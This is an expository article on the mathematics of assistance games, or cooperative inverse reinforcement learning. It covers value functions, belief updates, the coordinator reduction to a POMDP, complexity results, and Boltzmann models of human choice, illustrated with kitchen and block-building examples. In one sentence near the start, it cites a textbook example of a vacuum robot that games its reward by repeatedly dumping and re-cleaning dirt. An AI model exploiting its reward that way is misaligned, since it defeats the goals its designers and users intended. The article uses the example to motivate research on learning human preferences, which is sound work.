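# Value functions for cooperative human-robot games with unknown human preferences

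## The game, the hidden preferences and the mathematics needed

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot who work on the same task for the same reward, but only the human knows what brings that reward. The robot can be any machine that chooses actions, including software. Researchers use the model to work out how a machine should help people whose wishes it has to discover as it helps them. Much of the literature calls the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Its central quantity is the value function, which is the total reward the two can expect from a situation onwards, or from a situation and a particular joint action (the pair of actions that human and robot take in one step).

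The usual example is cooking. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a kitchen with three ingredients. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the meal she wanted and 0 otherwise. She cannot tell the robot directly which meal she wants, which represents the difficulty people have in specifying their preferences.

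The robot can safely add one unit of bread and one unit of meat at the start, because both meals need them. After that the recipes differ, and no action removes an ingredient, so adding one tomato rules out the sandwich and adding a second unit of bread rules out the soup. To help further, the robot has to learn from the human's actions which meal they want.

People are bad at writing the right objective into a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The best policy for that reward is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

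### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a list of parts, and later papers mostly keep the list with small changes.

- $S$ is the set of world states. In the kitchen, a state is the amount of each ingredient that is ready.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. They can differ: in the kitchen of Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread.
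- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the two take this joint action in state $s$.
- Θ is the set of possible preference parameters. The true one, θ, fixes what the human wants.
- $r(s, a^H, a^R; θ)$ is the reward, which both players receive.
- $P_0(s, θ)$ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

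θ can be anything that specifies the goal. For a programming assistant, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest a set of test cases that the code should pass. In their experiments, an assistant helps build houses in the video game Minecraft, and θ specifies every block of the finished house, which gives more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Earlier studies mostly used about ten values or fewer.

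The game starts with a random draw of the first state and of the preference parameter θ from the prior. θ then stays the same for the whole game. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior and observe the current state and each other's past actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The robot's policy can use the full history of states and actions, and the human's can also use θ. The robot does not observe rewards, so it cannot infer θ from them.

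Not every version keeps these last two features. In the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preference may change from round to round, though not in response to play, and the assistant sees each round's reward.

What the two players want to maximise is the expected discounted sum of rewards under their policies, $π^H$ for the human and $π^R$ for the robot:

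$$J(π^H, π^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} γ^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ)\Big]$$

The expectation is also taken over the draw of θ, so if a policy pair does well for sandwiches but fails at soup, its success counts only in proportion to how likely sandwiches are. The formula has no separate reward for the human teaching or the robot learning, so either happens only because it raises the shared total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the best pair of policies represents what the two could achieve if they could agree on everything before the human learns θ. Real people and robots can't make such an agreement, so a robot that follows its half of the best pair may not work well with everyone who uses the kitchen.

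### Planning when the reward is known

Leave the robot out for a moment and let the cook work alone, knowing her recipe. Her problem is then a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, the planner always sees the current state, and the future depends on the past only through that state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a standard account. Write $V(s)$ for the largest expected discounted reward that she can collect from state $s$ onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

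$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward from the best action now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to. The part in square brackets is the value of one action, usually written $Q(s,a)$.

Suppose the cook wants a sandwich, the discount factor is 0.9, and the action that finishes the meal earns a reward of 1. The state with one unit missing has a value of 1. With two units missing the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at the start, with all three missing, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she idles on the first step, she faces the same state one step later, so idling has a $Q$ of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. This is less than 0.81, so idling is not the best action. A helper who knew the recipe would cut the work from three steps to two and raise the starting value to 0.9.

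This calculation worked backwards from the finished meal. For a task with no fixed end, we can repeat it over longer and longer horizons, and the results converge to the equation's only solution as long as γ is below 1. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the task continues after each step. For example, a sum discounted at 0.9 equals the expected undiscounted sum when the task has a one-in-ten chance of ending after every step.

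### Planning when part of the state is hidden

The robot cannot use this equation directly, because it does not see the recipe. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the planner does not see the state. After each action it gets an observation instead, and the probability of each observation depends on the action and on the state that followed. The planner keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

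$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation and the denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The sum over $s$ predicts where the action has led, and the factor $O$ then favours the states that make the actual observation likely.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west. If it hits the end of the row, it stays put. At first the robot assigns a probability of one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and sees no goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After another move east, again with no goal, the probability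 for cell 4 rises to about 0.74. Not seeing the goal is evidence because a robot in cell 2 would probably have reached it by moving east.

The belief contains everything useful in the history. Two robots with different pasts and the same belief have the same prospects, and so the Bellman equation carries over with beliefs in the place of states:

$$V(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)\, r(s,a) + γ \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

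Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The same formula applies to every action, including those that gather information. It accounts for how stopping to ask a question or walking to the fridge affects both the world and the belief.

In the kitchen, the robot can observe all of the state except the recipe, θ. The recipe never changes, so the robot's belief is a probability for each θ, which is a single number when there are two recipes. Its observations are the human's actions. Malik and colleagues give an example of a plan in which the robot first prepares meat. If the human responds with bread, the robot prepares a second slice; if she responds with tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes; and if she also prepares meat, it does nothing.

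### From hidden goals to a game

Early models of assistance treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, an early conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, set up an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. Their longer journal article of the same title (2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP. The goal might be a dish the person wants to cook or a computer folder she wants to reach. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions, and the two take turns. The model includes a fixed policy for the person, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal and need not be a good policy.

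A second line of work started from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A robot could use this method to infer a human's reward by watching her, then act on that reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this approach. The first is easy to repair. If a robot watches a person get coffee in the morning and adopts her reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Its objective should instead be to maximise the human's reward, which means helping her get the coffee.

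The other, more fundamental flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches and that the human behaves like an expert on her own, doing the task as efficiently as she can. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person who knew the robot was learning might explain the steps or show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a button does. None of this fits the assumption of an efficient expert, so the game makes the human a player who can choose an action partly for what the robot will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of the game in which θ encodes a goal state, but they regard the treatment of the human as the key difference, because a person whose policy is fixed in advance has no reason to teach.

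The change makes the mathematics harder. If the human acts only on the recipe and the state of the food, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. Once she considers how the robot will interpret her actions, her choices depend on the robot's plan, which in turn depends on how it interprets her choices, so the probabilities in the formulas above are no longer given in advance. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single imaginary planner who picks both policies still faces a POMDP.

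Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has her own desires. The robot in an assistance game by definition has no desires of its own, so if the players coordinate well, anything that goes wrong comes from the robot's ignorance of θ. Building a robot that fits this definition is a separate problem.

### Who moves when

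Papers on assistance games differ on the order of moves within a step, and the order can change the value of the game. In the kitchen example, suppose one unit of bread and one of meat are ready, so a sandwich needs one more unit of bread and a soup needs two tomatoes. The robot gives the two recipes equal probability, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

In the games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues, both players choose at the same time, so the robot must choose before it has any sign of the recipe. If it prepares a tomato, it either helps finish the soup at once or ruins the sandwich, for an expected value of 0.5. If it waits, the human either finishes a sandwich by herself (value 1) or gets halfway to a soup that is ready one step later (value 0.9), for an expected value of 0.95, so waiting is better.

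Fisac and colleagues let the robot move first, and the human sees its action before choosing hers, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement. This prevents some clashes, since a human who sees the robot reach for the bread can leave it alone. But the robot still doesn't know her preferences, and in this kitchen its best action is still to wait, with a value of 0.95.

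When the human moves first, the robot sees her action and responds within the same step. If she prepares a tomato, the robot adds the other tomato, and if she takes bread, it does nothing. Either meal is ready at once, and the value is 1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this order, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026).

### A game with two blocks

The kitchen has too many states for much calculation by hand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work with a smaller task, in which a human and a robot build one of two Tetris-like shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which. She does not care where the shape stands or which way it faces, so placements that differ only in position or compass direction count as the same. Her first block therefore doesn't reveal which shape she wants. Both shapes contain one block on top of another, so the robot can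 safely put the second block on top of the first.

In a slightly simplified version, then, two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The human places a block, either at the side or on top. The robot sees where it went and places one more, again at the side or on top, and the game ends. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the team +1 and each wrong block −1, the same scoring that Laidlaw and colleagues use for their Minecraft houses. The total rewards are:

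| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward under goal A | Reward under goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

In the terms of the definition, both action sets are {side, top}, Θ is {A, B}, and placement always succeeds. The prior is the robot's starting probability for goal A, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The discount factor has no effect because there is only one round.

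If the human puts her block on top, the robot does not need to know the true goal, because replying at the side earns two points more than replying on top under both A and B. The decision is harder if she puts her block at the side, which is a correct opening for both goals. The right reply is then the side under A and the top under B, and the wrong reply earns 0 instead of 2.

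## What the value of a joint action depends on

Suppose for a moment that the robot also knows which meal the human wants. The two are then in effect one planner with two pairs of hands, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies, with joint actions in place of single ones. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the result the oracle value:

$$V^O(s;θ) = \max_{a^H,\,a^R}\Big[\, r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V^O(s';θ) \Big]$$

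No pair of policies can exceed the oracle value from state $s$ when θ is the true preference, because a robot that knows θ can always act as a robot without that knowledge would. In the block game, the oracle value is 2 under both goals. In the kitchen, it is 0.9 at the start for both meals. A sandwich takes three units of ingredients and a soup takes four, so two cooks need two steps for either one, and the reward of 1 comes on the second step.

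### What the oracle value leaves out

The real robot cannot make its actions depend on θ, and this changes what the human's actions are worth. At the first step in the kitchen, for example, both players move at the same time, the two recipes are equally likely, and the robot prepares bread. The human could prepare meat, which both recipes need, or she could prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and a tomato if she wants soup. These choices have the same oracle value, because in every case a robot that knew the recipe could help her finish on the next step.

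The human's two strategies for choosing an ingredient differ in value when the robot does not know which meal she wants. If she prepares meat regardless of which meal she wants, the robot learns nothing about the recipe. One unit of bread and one of meat are then ready, and the robot's best action is to wait, which has a value of 0.95. Discounted back one step to the start, that value is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If she instead prepares bread when she wants a sandwich and a tomato when she wants soup, the robot knows the recipe after one step, they finish on the second, and the value at the start is 0.9. The meal is equally close to completion in both cases, so the whole difference of 0.045 comes from what the robot has learned.

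The value also changes with the robot's belief, even when the food stays the same. Suppose again that one unit of bread and one of meat are ready, and let $p$ be the robot's probability that she wants a sandwich. If the robot waits, the expected value is $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.9$. If it adds a tomato, the expected value is $1-p$, because the tomato completes the soup but ruins the sandwich. Adding bread is worth $p$, which is never more than waiting. As $p$ falls from one half, the value drops from 0.95 to about 0.91 at $p = 1/11$. Below that, adding the tomato is better than waiting, and the value rises to 1 as the robot becomes certain that she wants soup. An equation for the value of this game therefore has to include the belief as well as the state.

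### Beliefs about beliefs

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that what the robot learns from the human's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Suppose she wants either soup or a sandwich, and the robot sees her prepare meat. If she would have prepared meat for either meal, the robot learns nothing about which one she wants, but if she would have prepared a tomato for soup, it learns that she wants a sandwich.

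Her policy, in turn, depends on how she expects the robot to interpret her. So the robot needs a belief about her preferences, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. Fisac and colleagues describe this as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, so a planner could never finish computing every level. Such hierarchies arise in most games where one player knows something the other doesn't, even games with a single move.

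### How hard the general problem is

An assistance game is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) with two agents. In a Dec-POMDP, several agents share one reward, and each agent chooses actions using only its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) shows how hard these problems are to solve when the number of steps is finite and smaller than the number of states.

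Earlier work on single agents showed that solving an MDP is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Since P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs exists. In the worst case the running time is probably doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

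The proof uses the problem of deciding whether an $n$ by $n$ grid can be tiled with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP version, the environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type for its own position, without seeing the other's. They get 0 if their answers fit the rules and −1 if they don't. If both are shown the same position, for example, they must name the same type. The agents can be sure of avoiding the −1 only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, describing the two positions bit by bit takes only $4\log_2 n = 40$ steps, but a policy has to list more than a million tiles.

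In general decentralised problems, neither agent can work out what the other has seen, so they have no common belief to plan from. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified easier classes, with complexity ranging from NEXP down to P, for example among problems where the agents' actions affect separate parts of the world. Assistance games are easier for a different reason: the human sees everything the robot sees, and her only additional knowledge never changes.

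### The imagined coordinator

Control theory provides the way to exploit this. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) begins with a small example. Two controllers see a shared bit, and each also sees a private bit and chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits a controller can see, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs of strategies.

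A hypothetical coordinator sees only the shared bit. It can't choose the actions directly, because the right ones may depend on the private bits, so it gives each controller a rule that names one action for each value of that controller's private bit. Each controller has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can search for the best pair separately for each value of the shared bit, so it evaluates 32 pairs instead of 256.

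For problems with many steps, Nayyar and colleagues proved that the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes all the controllers' private information. They also proved that the coordinator does exactly as well as the controllers could, since every set of controller strategies corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected total, and vice versa. The converse holds because the coordinator uses only shared information, so each controller can work out which rule the coordinator would have given it, and nobody has to act as the coordinator. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes this as an exact reduction, which preserves both the values and the solutions, unlike the many looser comparisons between games and one-agent problems.

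Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the idea to assistance games. Both players know the state and the past actions. The robot has no private information, so its rule is a single action $a^R$. The human's private information is θ, so her rule δ assigns an action to each possible θ. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot prepares bread in either case. This is the plan that earned 0.9 above.

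The coordinator also removes the hierarchy of beliefs. It chose the whole rule, so it knows what the human would have done under every θ and therefore what each of her actions indicates about θ. The robot can make the same calculation, and so can the human, because she has seen everything that goes into it. They all arrive at the same belief $b$, so no one has to guess what anyone else believes.

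### The Bellman equation over states and beliefs

Suppose the coordinator chooses rule δ and the human then takes action $a$. The new belief is

$$b_{δ,a}(θ) = \frac{b(θ)\,\mathbf{1}[δ(θ)=a]}{\sum_{θ'} b(θ')\,\mathbf{1}[δ(θ')=a]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[δ(θ)=a]$ is 1 if the rule assigns action $a$ to θ and 0 otherwise. The update rules out every preference for which she would have done something else, and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. For example, suppose three recipes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule assigns bread to the first and the third. Once she prepares bread, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0 and 0.29. The next state of the world adds no further evidence, because the transition probabilities depend on the actions and not on θ.

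When both players move at the same time, the value of a state and a belief is then

$$V(s,b) = \max_{δ,\,a^R} \sum_{θ} b(θ)\Big[\, r(s,δ(θ),a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,δ(θ),a^R)\, V\big(s',\, b_{δ,δ(θ)}\big) \Big]$$

The sum runs over the preferences, weighted by the current belief. For each preference, the rule gives the human's action, the joint action determines the reward, and the future value depends on the next state and the robot's updated belief. A rule that assigns different actions to different preferences may reduce the immediate reward but make up for it later, because the robot learns more about the human's preference from her action. If the human moves first, as in the block game, the only change is that the coordinator picks the robot's reply to each of her possible actions, using the updated belief.

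Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated the result as a theorem. For any assistance game, there is a POMDP with one planner and $|S| \cdot |Θ|$ hidden states, where the bars denote the number of elements in a set. For any pair of policies in the game, some policy in this POMDP earns the same total discounted reward. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about θ and, for the human's policy, θ itself.

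In an assistance game, the number of possible hidden states does not grow over time, because θ is the only private information and it stays fixed. If a player instead got a private yes-or-no observation at every step, she could have any of 1,024 private histories after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. The coordinator's hidden state would have to include this history, and its rule would have to specify an action for every possible history. In the kitchen, counting up to two units of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes gives 18 states of the food. With two recipes, there are 36 hidden states, however long the cooking goes on. The argument would fail if the robot had a private sensor, because the human could then no longer work out the robot's belief.

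The coordinator's problem can still be very hard, because POMDPs are themselves hard to solve and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that the problem remains hard even in repeated games where each player makes one move per round. Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers expect, no efficient algorithm for a central player who picks both policies can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies.

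### The team's value and the value for one preference

$V(s,b)$ is an average over people who might be in the kitchen. The human who is actually there knows her θ and can compute something more specific. Fisac and colleagues write it as $Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ)$. This is what the team can expect if her preference is θ, the robot's belief is $b$ and the two take this joint action:

$$Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ) = r(s,a^H,a^R;θ) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, V(s',b';θ)$$

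Here $b'$ is the robot's belief after it has seen $a^H$. $V(s,b;θ)$ is the value of $Q$ when both players take the actions that the coordinator's best plan assigns to them. The robot can't pick out the right one of these values, since it doesn't know θ. The best it can do is to weight each by its probability, and the result is the team value:

$$V(s,b) = \sum_{θ} b(θ)\, V(s,b;θ)$$

Malik and colleagues store a list of values, called an α-vector, for each plan the robot might follow, with one value for each combination of state and preference. The value of a plan at any belief is the average of its list, weighted by that belief. With one unit of bread and one of meat ready, the plan to wait has a value of 1 if the human wants the sandwich and 0.9 if the human wants the soup, while the plan to add a tomato has values of 0 and 1.

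The team value is an average over the meals the person might want, so it can hide large differences between people. When the robot gives the sandwich a probability of 0.5, it waits, and the team value is 0.95. When it gives the sandwich a probability of 0.05, it adds a tomato, and the team value is again 0.95. For someone who wants a sandwich, though, the value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The optimal pair of policies leaves her with 0 because few people want a sandwich, and she can no longer change the outcome at this point, though she could have one step earlier. If her policy is to prepare bread when she wants a sandwich and a tomato when she wants soup, both meals have a value of 0.9, whatever the robot believed at the start.

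### The coordinator's solution of the block game

The block game is small enough to solve in full. The human has two possible goals and two possible actions, so the coordinator has four rules to choose from. Let $b$ now be the robot's probability that the goal is A.

| Her block under A | Her block under B | Robot's belief in A afterwards | Robot's best reply | Team value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | still $b$ | side if $b$ is above ½, otherwise top | the larger of $2b$ and $2(1-b)$ |
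| side | top | 1 after side, 0 after top | side in both cases | 2 |
| top | side | 1 after top, 0 after side | side after top, top after side | $2(1-b)$ |
| top | top | still $b$ | side | $2(1-b)$ |

If the human puts her block at the side under both goals, she makes no mistake, but the robot has to guess the goal. If the goals are equally likely, it guesses wrong half the time and the team earns 1 on average. If she instead puts her block at the side for goal A and at the top for goal B, the team earns 2 under either goal, and therefore at every belief. No pair of policies can do better, because the oracle value is 2.

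The opposite rule, "top for A, side for B", reveals the goal just as clearly, but it earns no more reward than always putting the block on top, which reveals nothing about the goal. A block on top is wrong for goal A, and the robot can't remove it even if it knows exactly what the human wants. Information has value in this game only if the robot gets it early enough and revealing it doesn't sacrifice too much reward.

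Under the best rule, the robot places its block at the side whichever goal she has, so the pair would earn 2 even if they moved at the same time. But the robot still has to know the rule. If it thought that she would put her block at the side under both goals, and that B was more likely, it would respond to a side block by placing its own at the top, and earn nothing if her goal was A.

### What the coordinator takes for granted

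Everything so far assumes that the human and the robot settled on the same plan before she learned θ. A shared reward does not guarantee this, because several plans can be equally good. In one optimal plan for the kitchen example, the robot prepares bread in the first step while she prepares meat if she wants a sandwich and a tomato if she wants soup. In another, the robot also starts with bread, but she prepares bread for a sandwich and meat for soup. Both plans earn 0.9 for either meal. But if she wants a sandwich and follows the first plan while the robot assumes the second, the robot will take her meat as a sign that she wants soup, add a tomato and ruin the sandwich.

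Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that even when the human and robot cannot agree to follow the computed pair of policies, the pair might help train people to be better teachers. Two players may also reach a shared plan without a coordinator by reasoning about each other.

The other assumption is that the human always follows her rule. Malik and colleagues object that the robot's policy is optimal only if she is perfectly rational, which people are not. If she acts by mistake and the belief update rules out her true preference, that preference keeps probability zero whatever she does later. If she takes an action that the rule assigns to no preference, the update formula divides zero by zero and the robot's new belief is undefined.

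Suppose people in the block game follow the rule "side for A, top for B" but misplace the block one time in ten, and only 5% of them want A. Of 1,000 people, 50 want A, and 45 of those put their block at the side. The other 950 want B, and 95 of those put theirs at the side by mistake. So of the 140 people who put their block at the side, about twice as many want B as want A. But a robot that follows the coordinator's plan treats A as certain when it sees a block at the side, and puts its own block there too. It earns nothing in 95 of the 140 cases, where a block on top would have earned 2 each time.

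## Modelling the human's choices as probabilities

The coordinator's plan gives the human one action for each preference, so a single mistake can leave the robot certain of the wrong goal. Researchers usually replace this rule with a probability $π(a \mid θ)$ for every action she might take under each preference θ. As long as none of these probabilities is zero, no single action can rule out her true preference.

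The robot needs the probabilities both before and after she acts. Afterwards, Bayes' rule turns them into a new belief about θ. Beforehand, the robot uses them to work out what to expect. For a given θ, the value of a situation is now an average over the things she might do:

$$V(s,b;θ) = \sum_{a^H} π(a^H \mid θ)\, Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;θ)$$

Her probabilities can also depend on the state and the robot's belief. Malik and colleagues showed that a Bellman equation for the game still works with such a human, as long as her probabilities depend on the Q-values of her actions. This condition does not determine which probabilities to use.

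### Luce's rule and the Boltzmann formula

Most models start from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Give every option $o$ a positive number $v(o)$ for how desirable it is. The probability that a person chooses the option is its share of the total:

$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}$$

If one option is twice as desirable as another, people choose it twice as often, whatever else is on offer. Q-values can be negative, so they cannot serve as $v$ directly. The usual solution is to set $v = \exp(βQ)$, which gives the Boltzmann formula:

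$$π(a \mid θ) = \frac{\exp(β\,Q(a;θ))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(β\,Q(a';θ))}$$

The choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, because adding the same amount to every Q-value multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. With two actions whose Q-values differ by $d$, the human chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-βd})$.

A literal human in the block game acts as if no robot were learning from her and counts only her own block. Under goal A, a block at the side is worth 1 and a block on top is worth −1. With β = 1, she places her block at the side with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{-1})$, or 0.88. Under goal B, both placements are correct and worth 1, so she places it at the side with probability 0.5.

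The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly she favours the better action. At β = 0, she ignores the values and chooses at random. Under goal A, the probability of a side block rises from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.73 at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2, and it approaches 1 as β goes to infinity. Under goal B, it is 0.5 at every β because the two actions are equally good.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, the total reward is never more than 1, so at β = 1 the best action can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the worst. For a version with four recipes, in which the human and robot take account of each other's reasoning, Fisac and colleagues calculated that the pair would cook the right meal 29% of the time at β = 1, 70% at β = 2.5 and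 97% at β = 5.

The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, which a fixed error rate would not. If a person makes the wrong choice one time in ten when the right one is worth two points more, her β is about 1.1. With the same β, she would err one time in four when the difference is one point, and about one time in eighty when it is four.

### Which value goes into the formula

The value of the human's action usually depends on what the robot does next, so the modeller has to decide what the human expects the robot to do. This decision matters more than the exact form of the formula.

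The literal human above expects nothing from the robot. A second option is to assume she has a fixed expectation of how the robot behaves. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the Boltzmann formula uses the values of her actions given the other agent's current policy. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, also start from a probability for each robot action in each state, and in their simplest version she considers all robot actions equally likely. Malik and colleagues and Fisac and colleagues instead use values that account for how the robot will respond to what it learns from her.

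In the block game, these assumptions give very different people. All the probabilities below use β = 1.

| What she expects of the robot | Probability of a side block under A | Probability of a side block under B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: only her own block counts | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| It places its block at random | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| It always places its block at the side | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| It always places its block on top | 0.88 | 0.88 |
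| It learns from her, and starts with A and B equally likely | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| It learns from her, and starts with a 5% probability for A | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the human expects the robot to start without favouring any goal and to learn from her actions. If she wants B, a side block would lead the robot to guess A and place its own block at the side, which earns 0. A block on top earns 2, so she strongly prefers it. The literal human has the same goal and the same β but no such preference.

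In the last row, the robot is so sure of B that it replies on top even when the human puts her block at the side. If she wants A, she then gets 0 wherever she puts her block, so she has no reason to choose the side. The probabilities of her choices therefore depend on the robot's belief as well as on her goal.

The literal model is the easiest to compute, because her values do not depend on how the robot interprets her.

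### The soft Bellman equation

In tasks with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the human will do later, and her later choices are noisy too. If she plans ahead, she needs a value for a state in which she will choose by the Boltzmann formula. The most common approach replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives it once from economics and once from machine learning.

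Economists assume that she has private reasons. At each step, every action gets a small random bonus on top of its Q-value, which she can see and an observer can't. Perhaps the tomatoes happen to be within reach today. She takes the action with the largest sum. If the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with mean zero and a spread proportional to 1/β, the probability that an action wins is exactly the Boltzmann formula. The expected sum for the winning action is a "log-sum-exp":

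$$V(s) = \frac{1}{β} \log \sum_{a} \exp(β\,Q(s,a)), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

These two lines together are the soft Bellman equation.

In machine learning, she has no private bonuses but values variety. She picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise her expected Q-value plus $1/β$ times the entropy, $-\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, which is larger the more evenly she spreads her choices. Setting the derivative for each $q_a$ to zero gives

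$$Q(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{β}(\log q_a + 1) - η = 0$$

where η is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. So $q_a$ is again proportional to $\exp(βQ(s,a))$, and putting this back into the objective gives the same log-sum-exp. Kang proves that the two accounts lead to the same Q-values and the same behaviour. No record of states and actions, however long, could show which of them is true of a person.

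The soft maximum is at least as large as the ordinary one and exceeds it by at most $\log|A|/β$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so the gap shrinks to zero as β grows. Like the ordinary equation, the soft one has a single solution when γ is below 1, and applying it repeatedly converges to that solution.

Whether the soft equation is right depends on what the noise represents. For the literal human with goal A and β = 1, the better block is worth 1, the soft value is 1.13, and her noisy choices earn an average reward of 0.76. Under goal B she always earns 1, but the soft value is 1.69. The extra comes from the private bonuses, or from the entropy. It belongs in the value if her choices vary for reasons the robot can't see and she expects to have more such reasons later. If the variation is error, the soft value is too high and the average, which Fisac and colleagues use, is correct.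 A robot could sensibly use both, the soft equation to predict a person who plans this way and the average to calculate what the team will earn.

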